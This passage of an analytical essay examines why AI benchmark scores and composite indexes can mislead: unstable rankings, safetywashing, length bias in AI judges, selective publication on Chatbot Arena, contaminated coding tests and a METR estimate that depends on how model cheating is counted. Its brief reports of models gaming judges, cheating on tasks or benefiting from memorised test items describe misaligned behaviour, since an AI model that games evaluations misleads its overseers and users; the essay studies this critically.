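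Even small repairs can matter. In August, Artificial Analysis upgraded the AI models that grade answers and updated one test. It reported that most scores moved by less than a point, but one model's score moved by 2.7 points, nine times the gap between Astra and Sol on the version it was launching.

The index has since been updated to version 5.0 in October and to 5.0.1, the current version, in November. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* now gives Astra 57. The model's score has gone from 61 to 53 to 57, but these changes don't show whether the model became better or worse. None of the nine current tests was in the version the company introduced in January in its present form.

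### Why varied tests make rankings unstable

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. Zhang and Hardt measured how differently the tests in existing benchmarks ranked the models, and how much irrelevant changes could alter the overall ranking. The overall ranking was less stable in benchmarks whose tests ranked the models more differently.

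Some of this instability comes from the way a leaderboard combines results. HELM's leaderboard used the mean win rate, which is the share of the other models that a model beats, averaged over the tests. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests out of three. Two new models, C and D, then join the leaderboard:

| Test | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
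| 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |
| Mean win rate | A 67%, B 33% | B 78%, A 67% |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and the new models lose to B on every test. Averaging the scores themselves avoids this problem, but the average still depends on the weights and on how each test converts performance into points.

A ranking is fully stable only if all its tests put the models in the same order, and then one test would be enough. This is awkward for counterbalancing, since a counterweight is useful because it sometimes disagrees with the target. If the counterweight works, the overall ranking will depend on how much weight it gets, which somebody has to decide.

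### How many things the tests measure

Nine tests may measure far fewer than nine separate abilities. One way to check is to look for a single underlying factor that accounts for most of the differences between models. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the largest factor accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If every pair among nine tests has a correlation of 0.8, one common factor explains 82% of the variance in scores, so the tests largely duplicate each other. At a correlation of 0.3, the share falls to 38%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found one large common factor in real benchmark scores. The second-largest factor distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at mathematics and vision, a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

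Good tests can share a strong common factor, because models may tend to improve at everything together, as students who are good at physics are often good at chemistry. But an error shared by the tests, such as a bias toward a certain style of answer, would also raise the correlations.

The overlap is a bigger problem for a counterbalancing measure. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined dozens of models and safety benchmarks and found that scores on many of the benchmarks rose with general capability and training compute. A developer could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety, without having done any safety work.

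Such a benchmark can't counterbalance capability, because its score rises with the target, like the cost measure in the American job-training programme.

Choosing safety tests that have low correlations with capability doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Safetywashing* warns that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. A test that gave random scores would also have no correlation with capability.

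### Paired measures inside an index

The Artificial Analysis index contains a counterbalancing pair of metrics, both from a test of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the questions it doesn't get right on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Guessing more may raise a model's accuracy, but it should also raise its hallucination rate.

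In version 5.0.1, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. It can do the following with the other 60:

| Response to the other 60 questions | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits it doesn't know | 40% | 0% | 9.0 |
| Guesses, and gets 6 right | 46% | 100% | 4.6 |

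With these weights, a model that guesses blindly loses almost half its points. But guessing on one of those questions still raises its expected score if it has a better than 46% chance of being right, so even well-chosen weights allow many wrong answers. Whether that is too many depends on the user. A lawyer looking for precedents, for example, might want a model that answers only when it is nearly certain.

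Real models can also improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that Grok 4.3 had gained 8 points on accuracy over an earlier version and lost 8 on avoiding hallucinations. With the current weights, these changes would add 0.4 points to its total. Readers would notice the loss if they saw both results, but the total alone would show only a small improvement. Astra improved on both measures compared with Sol, which is much better evidence that it had become more reliable.

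The index also withholds credit when a model breaks rules. On AutomationBench-AA, a model gets credit for each objective it completes in simulated office software, but it scores zero on a task if it breaks any of the task's rules. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra averaged 68.5% under this scoring method but completed every objective without a violation on only 41.6% of tasks.

The pass mark is strict within the test, but it has little effect on the index because the test counts for only 5% of the total. If a model breaks a rule on a tenth of the tasks and would otherwise have completed them perfectly, it loses half a point out of 100. It could make that up by improving its Terminal-Bench score by 5 points. To prevent this, the index would need to apply the pass mark to the total.

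In December, the company introduced a separate safety index that scores how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. Measuring both should at least stop a model from getting a top score by refusing everything.

### Correcting for length and style

Another option is to keep the measure and remove the effect of a known exploit. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model, and the judge tends to prefer long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated how much length differences affected the judge's choices, then calculated how often each model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's.

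Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If the extra length of its answers contributes 0.25 to that figure, correcting for length leaves a log-odds of 0.16, or a win rate of 54%.

To see how easily someone could game the benchmark, Dubois and colleagues told one model to be either concise or verbose. Its uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending only on this instruction. With the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the ranking's correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

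Human voters had similar preferences. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) adjusted Chatbot Arena's rankings for answer length, headings, lists and bold text in *Does Style Matter?* Some small models, including GPT-4o mini, fell, while larger ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

These corrections work well against the exploits they cover, but a statistical adjustment for length can't easily separate useful explanation from padding, so it may penalize answers that explain more. The corrections also don't prevent other exploits. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question. The reply's wording interfered with the AI judge's evaluation enough that the null model won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, even with the correction for length.

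### Choosing which version to publish

A developer can also raise its score without changing how any answer looks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

When developers use votes to choose between versions of a model, the highest score will be partly due to luck, as it would be if they chose with a held-out test. Style control doesn't correct for this because it adjusts only for how the answers look. The remedy would be to publish every version's score, or to discard the votes used to choose a version and collect new ones.

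New votes would remove the luck, but a company that tests 27 versions would keep some of its advantage because it learns which one voters like most, and that may not be the one that helps them most. Singh and colleagues also found that access to votes was unequal. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their experiments, training on such data improved results on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms.

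Corrections for style and limits on private testing therefore deal with separate problems, and a leaderboard needs both. Adding more benchmarks would make it harder to benefit from luck, since a version that was lucky on one would probably not be lucky on the rest. But if a developer can choose which benchmark results to announce, it can again pick the ones where it scored well.

### Replacing a coding benchmark

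When people learn how to beat a benchmark, its users often replace it. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes the project's tests. OpenAI introduced this version in 2024, after software developers had screened the problems for mistakes.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. If the tests for those 82 problems rejected every solution written without knowledge of the original code, an excellent programmer could not score above about 84%, but a model that could reproduce that code from its training data could score higher.

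OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with harder problems. In July, about five months later, it withdrew that recommendation as well. The coding results in OpenAI's September announcement of Astra include neither benchmark.

Replacing a benchmark differs from counterbalancing it because developers still face only one measure at a time. They can adapt to the new benchmark as they did to the old one, much as American job-training centres adapted each time officials changed their targets. A counterbalancing measure would be used alongside the original to check what a high score leaves out. For example, an evaluator could keep counting passed tests and also assess the quality of the code.

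METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has studied whether code that passes tests is also ready to merge into a project. *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) tested an AI agent on 18 tasks from two large software projects. The agent's code passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to merge. It often lacked documentation or tests of its own, or didn't follow the project's conventions. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review AI-written code that had passed the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They would have rejected about half of it, even after METR allowed for how often maintainers reject human code.

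The test scores overstated how much usable code the models produced, but the models had not necessarily gamed the tests. The tests weren't designed to measure documentation or style, and a developer could have fixed some of the code quickly. METR tested agents from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Some newer benchmarks are designed to score code by the maintainers' standard. FrontierCode 2.0, which now counts for 15% of the Artificial Analysis index, grades code on whether a maintainer would merge it, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. But it uses tests and an AI judge with a rubric instead of maintainers, so a model could learn what the judge gives high scores to, as happened in training with rubric rewards.

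Instructions can also affect a model's score. When OpenAI ran Astra on an earlier version of FrontierCode, it added a message telling the model to follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary test files, because the aim was "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says that it didn't tune the message for the benchmark and that Codex, its coding product, uses similar wording. The score may therefore be a fair guide to how Astra performs in Codex, but it isn't directly comparable with the score of a model that didn't get such a message.

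### How far private tests help

Private test questions are meant to make replacing benchmarks less urgent. Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private tests in its index to 40% in September to make the index harder to game, then raised it to 45% in the next version. Counted the same way, the weight is now 60%.

Private tests prevent developers from training on the exact questions or answers, but not from training on similar tasks, which may improve the score more than it improves the model's other work. If a private test counts towards a published ranking, developers still have a reason to target it, so it isn't a held-out measure.

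A gap between scores on old and new questions is a better sign of gaming. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the flaws in the test, so it built another version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%.

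These figures show that Astra's 100% on the original was a poor guide to how it would handle new flaws. They also suggest that the original understated Astra's lead over Sol, which was 21.5 points on the original but sevenfold on the new set. They don't show how much Astra had memorised, because the recent flaws may just have been harder.

### Several results from one test

Evaluators can sometimes expose a weak measure by scoring the same test in more than one way. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its published estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated.

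The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, so the result depends heavily on the rule for cheating. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which makes the two higher figures poor estimates of what Sol can do. Publishing all three is still useful, because readers couldn't tell from one figure how much the rule affects the result.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are similar. The benchmark puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments and scores how efficiently they work out what to do. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, scored Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

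The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies, while OpenAI's may be closer to what its customers get. OpenAI says in a footnote that its harness changes two settings to better match real use and does not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. But its table puts Astra's 99.9% next to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Using Astra's score from the standard harness would reduce the gap from 69.7 points to 32.5.

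In both examples, METR and ARC Prize each changed one assumption and reported the effect on the score, without adding a new construct or new tasks. This takes much less work than writing another benchmark. It also gives readers two conflicting numbers for the same thing, which is when using several measures should best prevent surrogation.

### What readers take a score to mean

Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, asked 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and judge whether they measured what they were meant to. Many were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or safety, but lacked a clear or agreed definition of it. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest had little help in telling real differences from chance.

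These weaknesses in the benchmarks don't show what readers believe. A customer could know that a coding score is only a rough guide and still choose the model with the highest one, because testing the models herself would take weeks. That would be a reasonable shortcut, not surrogation. She would be surrogating if she had the results of her own tests and still thought that the model with the higher benchmark score must be better at programming.

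The conditions for surrogation are present because intelligence is abstract, while an index score such as 57 is concrete and easy to compare. Artificial Analysis tells readers that its index has limitations and may not suit every use, but also describes it as more useful for comparing language models than any other metric. Version changes can also confuse readers. When the company introduced version 4.0 in January, the top score dropped from 73 to 50 because it had chosen harder tests, VentureBeat reported.

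Researchers could test whether a scorecard helps by asking people to choose between two models for legal research, where invented answers do a lot of harm. One model would have a higher total score, but the other would hallucinate much less. Some participants would see only the total scores, some only the component scores, and some both. If people who saw both still chose by the total, the component scores would have done little to prevent surrogation.

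Composite scores shown with their components matter here because many readers see AI benchmark results in that form. Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of language models, for example, shows each model's total from the Artificial Analysis index with its results in the index's four categories. Laboratory experiments found less surrogation among managers when their pay depended on several measures, but the gallery's readers have no such incentive to look beyond the total, so the finding may not apply to them.
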